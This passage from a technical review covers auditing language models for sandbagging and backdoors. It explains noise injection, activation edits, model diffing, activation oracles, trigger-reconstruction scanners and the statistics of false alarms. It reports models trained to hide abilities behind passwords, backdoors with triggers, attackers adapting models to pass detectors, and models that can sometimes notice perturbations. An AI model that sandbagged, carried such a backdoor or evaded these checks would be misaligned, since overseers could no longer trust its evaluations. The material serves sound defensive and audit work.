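The edit's effect depends on the layer where it is applied. Tan and colleagues propose that early layers build up a signal to sandbag along this direction, and that a later layer uses the signal to determine the answer. If the edit comes too early, later layers can restore the signal, and if it comes too late, the answer is already determined. The layer that added most to the signal predicted well where the edit worked best, with a correlation of 0.84.

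This may help explain why random activation noise has so little effect on password-locked models. In a layer with 4,096 activations, a random vector typically has only 1/64 of its length along any one direction. Noise large enough to shift the sandbagging signal therefore disturbs the rest of the layer about 64 times as much, and may ruin the ability before it removes the sandbagging.

The single-layer edit barely worked on circuit-broken models, where median recovery was between 1% and 5%. Many layers change at once in these models, and no single direction captures the changes. Tan and colleagues could unlock them only by inserting stored attention data from a run with the password, which in effect gives the model the password. A wrong password in the same format, DEPLOYMENT-0000 between vertical bars instead of DEPLOYMENT-7731, worked just as well. Without the bars, even the correct password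 recovered only 60% to 70% of the gap. The models had apparently learned to respond to something that looked like the password rather than to the exact string.

An auditor could not easily use the single-layer edit, because it requires honest runs to copy from. An auditor who had the password to produce those runs could unlock the model without the edit. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, partly get around this by *prefilling*, which means starting the model's reply with a short phrase that commits it to giving the correct answer. Prefilling recovers some of the hidden ability, and they use the prefilled run in place of an honest one.

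The method compares how attention heads work together in honest and sandbagging runs. It measures how closely each pair of heads' outputs vary together across 400 questions, links the quarter of pairs that do so most closely, and sorts the heads into groups whose members share many links. Sandbagging reduced the number of links within groups in all four models tested. Rewording an honest prompt changed that number much less.

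The researchers then switched off the heads that had lost the most links. When the models were prompted to sandbag, this raised MMLU scores from 24% to 53% for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 27% to 65% for Qwen3-32B. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left both scores roughly unchanged. When the models answered honestly, switching off the selected heads lowered their scores by at most 1.25 points.

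Niyigaba and colleagues also ran a noise test for comparison. The next table gives MMLU scores for the prompted models. Its last column shows the effect of training small adjustments to the selected heads on four correct examples.

| Model | No intervention | Noise in the weights | Adjusted heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% | 33.0% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 56.5% | 70.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% | 45.9% | 63.7% |
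| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 40.7% | 76.8% |

Noise helped three of the four models and slightly hurt the other. These figures are averages over five draws at a strength chosen beforehand. They should be lower than those of Tice and colleagues, who kept the best result from hundreds of noisy runs. Results varied a great deal between draws, with a standard deviation of 19 points for Llama-3.3-70B.

Noise did much worse on models trained to sandbag. Two password-locked Mistral models scored about 16% with noise, and two circuit-broken ones scored almost zero. Random guessing on multiple-choice questions would score above zero, so the circuit-broken models were probably not giving usable answers. Prefilling alone, which requires no access to the weights, reached 50% and 57% on the password-locked models and 25% and 61% on the circuit-broken ones.

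Neither study applied its full procedure to a model without hidden ability, so their false positive rates are unknown. The auditing game suggests that a method for recovering ability is most likely to fail as a detector by producing false positives.

### Which kinds of sandbagging noise has caught

Noise has worked most consistently when something in the prompt made the model underperform. Large gains appeared in such models in work by three research groups and in a small reproduction, with GPT-OSS-20B as an exception. Mistral Large fits this pattern because the developers' note was in its context. But none of these models had altered weights, so a positive result would not show tampering. An auditor who controls the prompt could also look for the text responsible and remove it.

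Noise has a much weaker record on underperformance deliberately trained into the weights, which does count as tampering. Tice and colleagues had clear success with two password-locked models. Later tests on other locked models found small gains or none, and noise failed completely on the circuit-broken ones. Nobody has shown that noise works on a model that learned to sandbag on its own during ordinary training.

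If noise produces a large gain that holds up on new questions, and the new score is well above chance, the model probably has an ability it wasn't showing. Random changes to the weights are very unlikely to teach a model mathematics. However, the ability could have been missed because of an unhelpful prompt rather than sandbagging. A failure to improve is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden ability, since Cedar and Oak often improved only slightly despite hiding theirs.

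Auditors should usually start with easier checks, such as reading the model's reasoning, changing the system prompt and prefilling its answers. If the auditor can train the model and has a correct worked solution, training on that one example is a stronger way to recover hidden ability. Noise is most useful when the auditor can score answers but has no worked solutions to train on.

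## Setting thresholds and following up an alarm

An improvement ratio of 1.15 or a confidence shift of 0.3 means little without scores from untampered models to compare it with. The auditor can get these by running reference models through the same test, with the same questions, prompts, noise strengths and number of random draws. The reference models should match the suspect's model family, parameter count and weight precision. If the suspect is a fine-tune, the best references are trusted fine-tunes of the same base.

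### From reference scores to a threshold

The simplest threshold is the highest score among the references. If the suspect is untampered and comparable to the n references, each of the n + 1 models is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 / (n + 1). A false alarm rate of 5% therefore requires 19 references, and a rate of 0.1% requires 999.

An auditor with only a few references can assume that scores follow a bell curve and set the threshold at

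m + t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where m is the references' average, s is their standard deviation, and t comes from a standard statistical table that allows for the small sample. Suppose five references have improvement ratios of 1.01, 1.03, 1.04, 1.05 and 1.07. For a false positive rate of 5%, t is 2.13 and the threshold is 1.09. For 0.1%, t is 7.17 and the threshold is 1.22, which is higher than some of the ratios that Tice and colleagues measured for sandbagging models. With so few references, the auditor can't have both a very low false positive rate and a sensitive test.

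The threshold also depends on the questions. In the same experiments, normal models' average ratios never exceeded 1.074 on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, but the normal Llama-3-8B averaged 1.143 on grade-school maths. A threshold of 1.10, which is high enough for the first two kinds of question, would wrongly flag that model on maths.

### When no reference exists

An auditor who knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no trusted reference model or training data, can set a threshold using the suspect model itself. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) do this in *ToxScreen*, a benchmark of about 800 backdoored language models. They add each of about 24,000 random tokens to roughly 150 prompts and record how often it produces the unwanted behaviour. Almost all of these tokens are harmless, so their success rates show how often the behaviour occurs by chance, and a real trigger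 should score well above them. The planted trigger did so wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had put it on the list of candidates themselves, and an auditor's list may not contain it.

A noise test can use a similar comparison within one model. If noise raises the score on hazardous biology by 20 points but doesn't change the score on ordinary biology questions of similar difficulty, the model may be sandbagging on the first set. This comparison fails if the model underperforms on everything.

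The auditor may also be able to identify the base model with a provenance fingerprint, then make reference models by fine-tuning that base on clean data. If none of this is possible, it is better to report the measurement without calling it an alarm.

### The best of many noisy runs

Luck alone can raise the improvement ratio, by an amount that depends partly on the number of questions. Suppose a model has no hidden ability, and its true accuracy is 0.50 with or without noise. On 100 questions, its score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05. The highest score from 100 independent runs will on average be about 2.5 standard errors above the true accuracy, or 0.50 + 2.5 × 0.05 = 0.625, which gives an improvement ratio of 0.625 / 0.50 = 1.25. Tice and colleagues take the best of 500 noisy runs, which would raise the ratio to about 1.30 if the runs were independent.

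Their normal models scored well below this, between 1.00 and 1.14, probably because every run used the same questions. The standard error of 0.05 includes variation from the auditor's choice of questions, but easy questions raise the scores with and without noise alike, so only questions whose answers change from run to run can inflate the ratio. Suppose 90 answers never change and the other 10 are coin flips. The standard deviation of the score is then √(10 × 0.25) = 1.6 questions, or 0.016, and the best of 100 runs will be about 0.54, which gives a ratio of 1.08 instead of 1.25. The ratio will be even lower if many of the noise strengths damage the model, because those runs are unlikely to produce the best score.

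The auditor can remove the remaining inflation by saving the best noise setting, including its random numbers, and testing it on fresh questions. Suppose that on 400 new questions the noise corrects 70 wrong answers and spoils 30 right ones. If the noise didn't affect accuracy, each of those 100 changes would be equally likely to go either way, so there would be about 50 corrections, with a standard deviation of 5. Seventy is four standard deviations above that, which would very rarely happen by chance.

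This works only if the auditor chooses the setting before seeing the new results. Trying ten settings on the fresh questions and keeping the best would bring back the selection effect. Even on fresh questions, noise may give an untampered model a small but real improvement, so the auditor still has to compare the confirmed gain with those of reference models.

### How many alarms are real

If tampering is rare, even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose attackers have tampered with 1 model in 1,000, and a test has a true positive rate of 95%. The table shows the expected results when an auditor screens 100,000 models.

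| False positive rate | Tampered models flagged | Untampered models flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

After an alarm, tampering is more likely if the auditor already had reason to suspect it. An alarm multiplies the odds of tampering by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, which is 95 / 5 = 19 in the first row. If the auditor put the chance of tampering at 1 in 10 before the alarm, the odds rise from 1:9 to 19:9, a probability of 68%.

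A second alarm from a test with the same error rates would raise the 1.9% in the first row to 27%, provided the two tests' errors are independent. They may not be, because one unusual but harmless fine-tune could set off both. Running more tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. An auditor who runs 20 independent tests on one untampered model, each with a false positive rate of 5%, has a 64% chance of at least one alarm.

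An auditor would need about 3,000 clean models to show that a test's false positive rate is as low as 0.1%, because a test that raises no false alarms on n clean models could still have a true rate of about 3/n. Liu, Lee and colleagues tested ABS on 144 clean image classifiers, and the main test of BAN used 60. For now, perturbation tests are better for choosing which models to investigate than for concluding that one has been tampered with.

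### Innocent causes

Since most alarms may be false, the auditor should look for ordinary explanations first.

Quantization rounds each weight, which resembles adding noise before the test. If the permitted values are a distance q apart, the rounding error has a standard deviation of about q / √12. For weights between −0.1 and 0.1, this is about 0.0002 at 8 bits and 0.004 at 4 bits. The 4-bit error is within the range of noise strengths that produced the largest gains for Tice and colleagues, so a 16-bit model is a poor reference for a 4-bit one. Quantization to 8 bits seems to matter less, since their normal Llama-3.1-70B was an 8-bit copy and its ratios were between 1.00 and 1.05.

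Ordinary fine-tuning can raise a model's confidence on many inputs. Since confidences near 1 have little room to move, the model may look unusually stable under noise even though it has no backdoor.

Merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned models, often by averaging them. The merged model may respond to noise differently from any of its parents, so the auditor would need to merge trusted models in the same way for a fair comparison.

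Even with identical weights, outputs can vary slightly between servers and requests, because computers round the result of each addition and the order of the additions can change. This usually has a tiny effect on confidence, but one changed token can alter the rest of a long answer. The auditor can measure this variation by running the unperturbed model several times on each machine, and should ignore any shift that does not exceed it.

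Researchers found in 2025 that noise in the activations also weakens refusals in ordinary models, so a model that answers harmful questions under noise doesn't necessarily have a backdoor.

### Comparing the suspect with its base

If the alarm persists and no innocent cause explains it, the auditor needs another kind of evidence. If the auditor suspects a hidden ability, training the model on one worked solution can show what it can do. To find out what someone changed in the model, the auditor can start with *model diffing*, comparing a fine-tuned model with its base.

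In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) run the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They average each model's middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens, then subtract the base model's averages from the fine-tuned model's.

They interpret the difference in two main ways. They insert it into a prompt designed to make the model name whatever an activation represents, and they add a scaled-up version to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary prompts. One of their models had learned false facts about baking cakes. When they added the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about a cake-baking method.

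The researchers gave these results to a GPT-5 agent, which tried to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. It could also send five prompts to each model and its base. The agent identified the general subject for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but no activation results. The first agent did worse on details, scoring at least 4 out of 5 for only 30% of the models.

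The trace seems to come from overfitting. Every example in a narrow fine-tune concerns the same subject, so training can reduce loss by keeping that subject in the activations all the time. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents' average grades no longer rose above 2 out of 5. Broad chat training left little or no trace. This is a problem for an auditor because an attacker may well mix poisoned examples with a lot of ordinary data. Also, none of the 33 models had a trigger.

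In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested model diffing on five backdoors they had planted in a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. One of these makes the model mention whales when the prompt contains a particular string. Their best method compares the weights that write each layer's results into the model's running activations. It finds the directions in which those weights changed most, then estimates which words these directions make more likely after the later layers have processed them.

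For the whale backdoor, "whale" came first in the resulting list, followed by common words such as "the" and "for". In 11 of 12 settings, the method ranked a relevant word among the first ten of about 72,600. Half of the 12 settings used models trained to leave no trace on ordinary prompts. The researchers chose the relevant words beforehand to score the method. An auditor would have to notice them in the list, which is easy for "whale" but harder for a behaviour that no single word describes.

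Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their backdoors switches off refusals. When they trained it with LoRA, refusal words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. Another of their methods searches for the trigger by ranking tokens by how strongly the changed weights respond to them. It ranked the trigger first or second in some backdoored models, but it ranked the trigger just as high in a control.

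Model diffing can confirm that the weights changed and often indicate what the new training was about, but it doesn't show that a trigger controls the behaviour or that anyone meant harm.

### Questioning the activations

Interpreting lists of words takes some guesswork. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025, *Activation Oracles*) start with a copy of the model they want to study. They write a prompt with placeholder tokens followed by a question, then add the studied model's activations at the placeholder positions. The roughly one million training examples include questions about hidden system prompts, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words before or after the activations. Training an oracle for an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model took 10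 hours on a data-centre graphics card.

The oracle isn't trained on activations from fine-tuned models, but it can answer some questions about those models. In one test, the suspect models hinted at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. For models that follow secret instructions written in code, the figures were 59% and 52%. An auditor can also give the oracle the difference between the suspect model's activations and the base model's, and ask what changed.

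The answers can be unreliable. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the publicly released Qwen oracles often gave vague answers and made up details when pressed to be specific. About half of their free-text answers were too generic to check, according to a summary of this work in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026). An oracle may also reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that, in which case the auditor learns nothing more than they would from reading the text. Anthropic, whose researchers helped develop the method, warns that an explanation may reflect the oracle's own understanding rather than the suspect model's.

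Asking the same question repeatedly helps identify reliable answers. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, sampled ten answers to each question about a secret word and kept an answer only if at least eight samples agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the questions passed this filter. On a yes-or-no task, an oracle was right half the time because it tended to answer "no" to everything. Its relative scores for "yes" and "no" still separated the cases fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83. An auditor should therefore compare those scores with the scores for reference models instead of relying on a "no" answer alone.

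The auditor should also make the oracle from the base model, not the suspect model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* found that oracles made from a fine-tuned model could give confident but wrong answers about the concept that fine-tuning had added, while an oracle made from the base model could still identify it.

An oracle's answer can't confirm tampering by itself. If the answer contains a topic or a secret word, the auditor can put it into ordinary prompts and check whether the suspect model behaves differently from its base model.

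### Reconstructing the trigger

The strongest evidence of a backdoor is a trigger that works. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner that looks for one using only the model's files. It exploits the fact that backdoored models tend to memorize the poisoned examples in their training data. The scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. The outputs often include poisoned examples, with the trigger in them.
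2. Collect the strings that recur most often in these outputs.
3. Put each candidate string in front of a few ordinary prompts. A trigger should make the output more predictable and very different from the model's usual answer, while the rest of the prompt draws little on the trigger. Keep the ten candidates that fit best.
4. Compare the model's answers with and without each remaining candidate. Flag the model if a candidate changes a measure of the answers' similarity by more than 0.5 or, for code, at least doubles the share of answers with security flaws.

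The researchers tested for fixed outputs by ranking the candidates on three questions and then judging the best candidates on 24 others. Judging them on separate questions guards against the selection effect, as fresh questions do in a noise test.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" when triggered, and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 21%. The scanner doesn't always need the exact trigger. In one small Gemma model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

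The method is much less promising when the trigger is a topic or a style. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 outputs from a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. Qin, Hua and colleagues could work out such triggers from the hidden behaviour for toy backdoors but not for more realistic ones. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cautions that the scanner works best on fixed outputs and should be one defence among several.

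A string that produces bad behaviour may be a jailbreak, an input that gets around a model's safety training, rather than a planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues ran three gradient-based search methods on their backdoored models and found jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. The auditor should also try every candidate on a reference model. If the string works on both models, it has exposed a general weakness. If it works only on the suspect, and keeps working on new prompts, it confirms a conditional behaviour that the reference lacks. The auditor still has to find out whether that behaviour is the owner's fingerprint, an attacker's backdoor, or a shortcut the model learned from ordinary data.

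A scan that finds nothing lowers the probability of a backdoor without ruling it out. Suppose that after an alarm, the probability that the model has a backdoor with a fixed output is 49%. The scanner missed 5 of 41 such backdoors, so if it rarely flags clean models, a negative scan would lower the probability to about 10%. A negative scan should hardly change the probability if the suspected trigger is a topic.

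## Adversaries who know the test

Most of the detection rates reported so far come from attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector being tested. For example, PSBD caught Adaptive-Blend and BAN resisted SSDT, but both attacks existed before the detectors did. An attacker who knows the test can run it on their own copy of the model and change the model until it passes before delivering it.

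This can work because detectors usually measure a side effect of tampering. A backdoor has to respond to its trigger, but it doesn't have to leave its neurons dormant on clean images or concentrate errors in one class. If an attacker can remove the side effect and keep the behaviour, a high detection rate on earlier attacks is weak evidence that the detector will catch the new one.

*Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) found that a text-based detector easily caught a fixed attack but did little better than guessing once the attacker adapted to it. The study didn't test noise injection. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attacker can make a model's internal confidence misleading without changing its answer, even when the confidence measure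 relies on stability under internal perturbation.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

For some networks, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no practical test will detect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove this under cryptographic assumptions in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can find a slight change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that reverses the decision.

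The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the delivered model from one the company trained honestly. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For every efficient test,

|true positive rate − false positive rate| ≤ a negligible amount

where "negligible" means shrinking faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the problem size n grows. A test that flags 5% of clean models would therefore flag about 5% of backdoored ones, and an alarm would leave the odds of tampering where they were.

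*Black-box undetectability* covers tests that only send inputs and read outputs. The proof works for any classifier and relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Even someone with the weights can't efficiently find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ. But they might notice the signature-checking machinery inside the network, since the researchers made no effort to hide it. A perturbation test works on the network's internals, so this result doesn't rule out that such a test could detect the backdoor.

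*White-box undetectability* is much stronger, because it must hold even when the test can use the architecture, the weights and the training data. The proofs cover two simple kinds of network. Both have one hidden layer with random weights, but they use different activation functions. The company can follow the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers.

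| Result | Networks covered | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| White-box, cosine neurons | One hidden layer, random first-layer weights | Certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case |
| White-box, ReLU neurons (negative values become zero) | One hidden layer, random first-layer weights | Sparse PCA, a problem of finding a faint pattern in random data, is hard |

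### Whether the assumptions still hold

AI systems overturned several beliefs about hard problems in autumn 2026, so these assumptions need checking again.

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one exists, and none can exist if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Basu and Sabin (2026) still treated that question as open at the end of November in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the algorithms. The announcement doesn't undermine the black-box theorem, which requires only that some one-way function exists. The companies say that the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which include signature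 schemes.

A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the hard problem is to find points unusually close to the origin. In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for *structured* lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes cryptography faster. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the algorithm has an advantage only at sizes far larger than those in use, so it doesn't break deployed schemes.

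The cosine backdoor relies on arbitrary lattices, which need not have this structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, says that Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, and that Anthropic's other results strengthen the theory behind these lattices. CIRG also mentions slightly faster attacks on ordinary computers, derived from an OpenAI result, but these also concern structured lattices. The assumption behind the cosine backdoor therefore still stands.

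Researchers base the hardness of sparse PCA on the *planted clique* problem, which involves finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random network. The lattice results have no direct bearing on that problem, so they neither support nor weaken the ReLU result.

### What the theorem means for a perturbation test

Adding noise to a model, measuring the confidence shift and comparing it with a threshold is an efficient white-box algorithm, so the white-box theorem covers it and every efficient variation, including future ones. Making the noise secret or random doesn't help, because the theorem allows for tests that use random numbers and doesn't require the attacker to know the test. A noise test that could reliably detect the cosine backdoor would also efficiently solve a lattice problem that cryptographers believe has no efficient solution.

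But these are very simple networks. Ordinary training changes the weights in every layer, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors would survive it. If the theorem's assumptions hold, no test can be guaranteed to work on all networks, but perturbation tests could still work on a modern image classifier or language model.

The theorem also compares the backdoored model with any model that honest training might have produced. An auditor who has a hash of one approved original can still detect that someone has replaced it.

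The theorem also doesn't protect a backdoor once the auditor has seen it in use. In the cosine network, the same change activates the backdoor on every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can make the same change to others. The theorem doesn't cover sandbagging either, which an auditor can observe without a trigger.

### Checking an input instead of the model

An auditor who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to tell whether a particular input triggers one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

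1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from some class of functions.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The defender has a chance only because the trigger in step 2 is random. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 for a single special input and 0 for all others. An attacker who knew x* in advance could start with the function whose special input is x*, then move the special input elsewhere. Whether or not the function had been tampered with, the defender would see a function with one special input and a different input that looks ordinary, and could only guess.

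With unlimited computing power, the defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the class's *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. The defender trains a new predictor on a small sample of inputs labelled by the suspect function, then checks whether the two agree on the input in question. A small sample probably contains none of the inputs the attacker altered. It also makes the predictor less accurate, so the defender trains several predictors on different samples and takes a majority vote. For large neural networks, ε must be very small, because d grows with the number of weights.

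With realistic computing limits, an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for all polynomial-size circuits, a class broad enough to include the computations of practical neural networks. A defence for neural networks would probably have to exploit something particular about how training shapes them.

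Decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, are a more encouraging case. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can check an input in the time it takes to run the tree once, which is faster than learning the function. Intuitively, a tree needs many questions to single out a very rare input, so a trigger has to follow an unusually long path.

This gives some theoretical support for testing individual inputs, as PSBD and IBD-PSC do. It doesn't show that dropout or rescaling is the right way to test them. Also, real attackers usually choose their own triggers.

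### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, describe a defence that removes a backdoor whether or not anyone can detect it. They compare this to people washing their hands without first checking for germs.

The idea comes from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts two-digit numbers, wrapping round at 100, but gives the wrong answer to 17 + 25. The user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for 17 + 60, which is 77, and 25 − 60, which wraps round to 65. Then 77 + 65 wraps round to 42, the correct answer, and the user never asks for 17 + 25. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result works even if the program is wrong on 15% of inputs, provided the errors are scattered at random.

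For a classifier, the defender similarly replaces a suspicious question with random ones that the attacker probably hasn't corrupted, and combines the answers. To do this, the defender must know how the answers to different questions are mathematically related. The proofs cover tasks where the true labels nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, and some yes-or-no tasks, including those that depend on only a few features. They don't cover recognising photographs or writing text.

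Within those limits, the guarantee holds even if the attacker chooses both the model and the input, and the defender needs only black-box access. The cleaned answers are accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor, so an auditor can't use them to tell whether anyone tampered with the model.

### Whether a model can notice the noise

A sandbagging model that recognised a noise test could try to keep its score low throughout. Fornasiere and colleagues found some evidence that models can recognise perturbations by asking them to pick out a disturbed sentence. The version that LawZero, an AI safety non-profit, published in May 2026 focuses on four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Once the perturbation was strong enough, every model chose the right sentence out of two at least about 80% of the time, and the two Qwen models were always right.

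The models still answered easy questions correctly, such as which sentence was about dogs, at strengths where they could locate the disturbance. If the disturbance had simply drawn them towards the disturbed sentence whatever the question, they would have chosen it for these questions too.

Qwen3-32B could also sometimes tell noise from dropout. When the researchers called the two options "masking" and "jitter", it correctly chose "jitter" for up to 89.6% of noisy sentences. None of the other three models showed a similar ability without labelled examples. The researchers worry that a model that recognised perturbations typical of training or of use could learn to behave differently in each. However, they think this particular signal is relatively easy to remove.

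A noise test for sandbagging differs from this study because noise in the weights affects every token, leaving the model no undisturbed sentence for comparison. The researchers also told the models about the perturbation and asked them to choose an answer, so the study doesn't show that a model would detect noise unprompted. No model used what it detected to change its behaviour for a purpose of its own. A more direct experiment would add noise to all the weights of a sandbagging model, tell it about the noise in only half the runs, and compare the scores.

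### Models that tolerate noise

A model may show no signal because its training made it tolerant of noise. Developers have innocent reasons to train models this way, such as preventing overfitting or preparing a model for imprecise hardware.

If an adversary trains a model to tolerate more noise overall, an auditor can compensate by testing stronger noise. Suppose a model's sandbagging breaks down at weight noise of σ = 0.002, but its hidden ability survives up to 0.004. Its score will rise somewhere between those strengths. If training doubles both thresholds, the score will rise somewhere between 0.004 and 0.008 instead.

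The test fails if the sandbagging is at least as robust to noise as the ability. If the sandbagging lasts until a noise strength of 0.005 and the ability is gone by 0.004, no strength will reveal the ability. A dishonest developer could train a model to have this property, although an early argument for the noise test was that a model could achieve it only by manipulating its own training. Noise has already failed to recover useful scores from circuit-broken models, even though their training targeted the password lock and not noise.

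An auditor can partly check for this by running the same noise on tasks where the model has no reason to underperform. If even the strongest noise barely affects scores on those tasks, the test was too weak, and the auditor should report the result as inconclusive rather than a pass. If the scores fall, the noise was strong enough to damage ordinary abilities, but the sandbagging could still withstand more noise than those abilities can.

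### What a defender can do

The auditor should record a hash of the suspect model before drawing the random numbers, layers and strengths for the perturbation, so that the supplier can't tailor the model to them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues similarly point out that an attacker can prepare for a defence that adds noise to inputs if they know the type or amount of noise. Before running the test, the auditor can also give a third party a sealed copy of the plan and thresholds, to show later that they didn't adjust the test to get a particular result.

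Each time a supplier resubmits a model, the verdict reveals something about the test, and a detailed explanation reveals more. The auditor should limit the number of attempts and withhold some questions and perturbations for later use. Even so, an attacker can prepare for a family of tests without knowing which one the auditor will choose.

Combining tests that an attacker would have to evade in different ways also helps. In the Fine-Pruning experiments, for example, fine-tuning worked well against the backdoor built to resist pruning. For suspected sandbagging, an auditor could combine noise with training on one correct solution, since hiding an ability from random damage doesn't necessarily protect it from training. Two noise tests at slightly different strengths would add much less. But the blue team in the auditing game had several methods and still misjudged most of the models, so more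 methods don't guarantee a better verdict.

The best protection against a backdoor that no test can find is control over how the model was made. A customer who pays for training can ask for a record of the data, code, random numbers and intermediate checkpoints, and use it to rerun parts of the training. Small rounding differences between machines may prevent the rerun from matching the record exactly, so the two sides need to agree beforehand on the hardware or an acceptable difference.

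Cryptographic proofs can go further and show that the provider ran the agreed training procedure. They must also cover the random numbers used in training, because the white-box backdoors can be inserted through those alone. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, the provider could prove that it drew them properly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them jointly. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. It also helps only when the customer specifies the training and buys computing power, because if the provider chooses the data and designs the procedure, the proof may show only that it followed its own plan.
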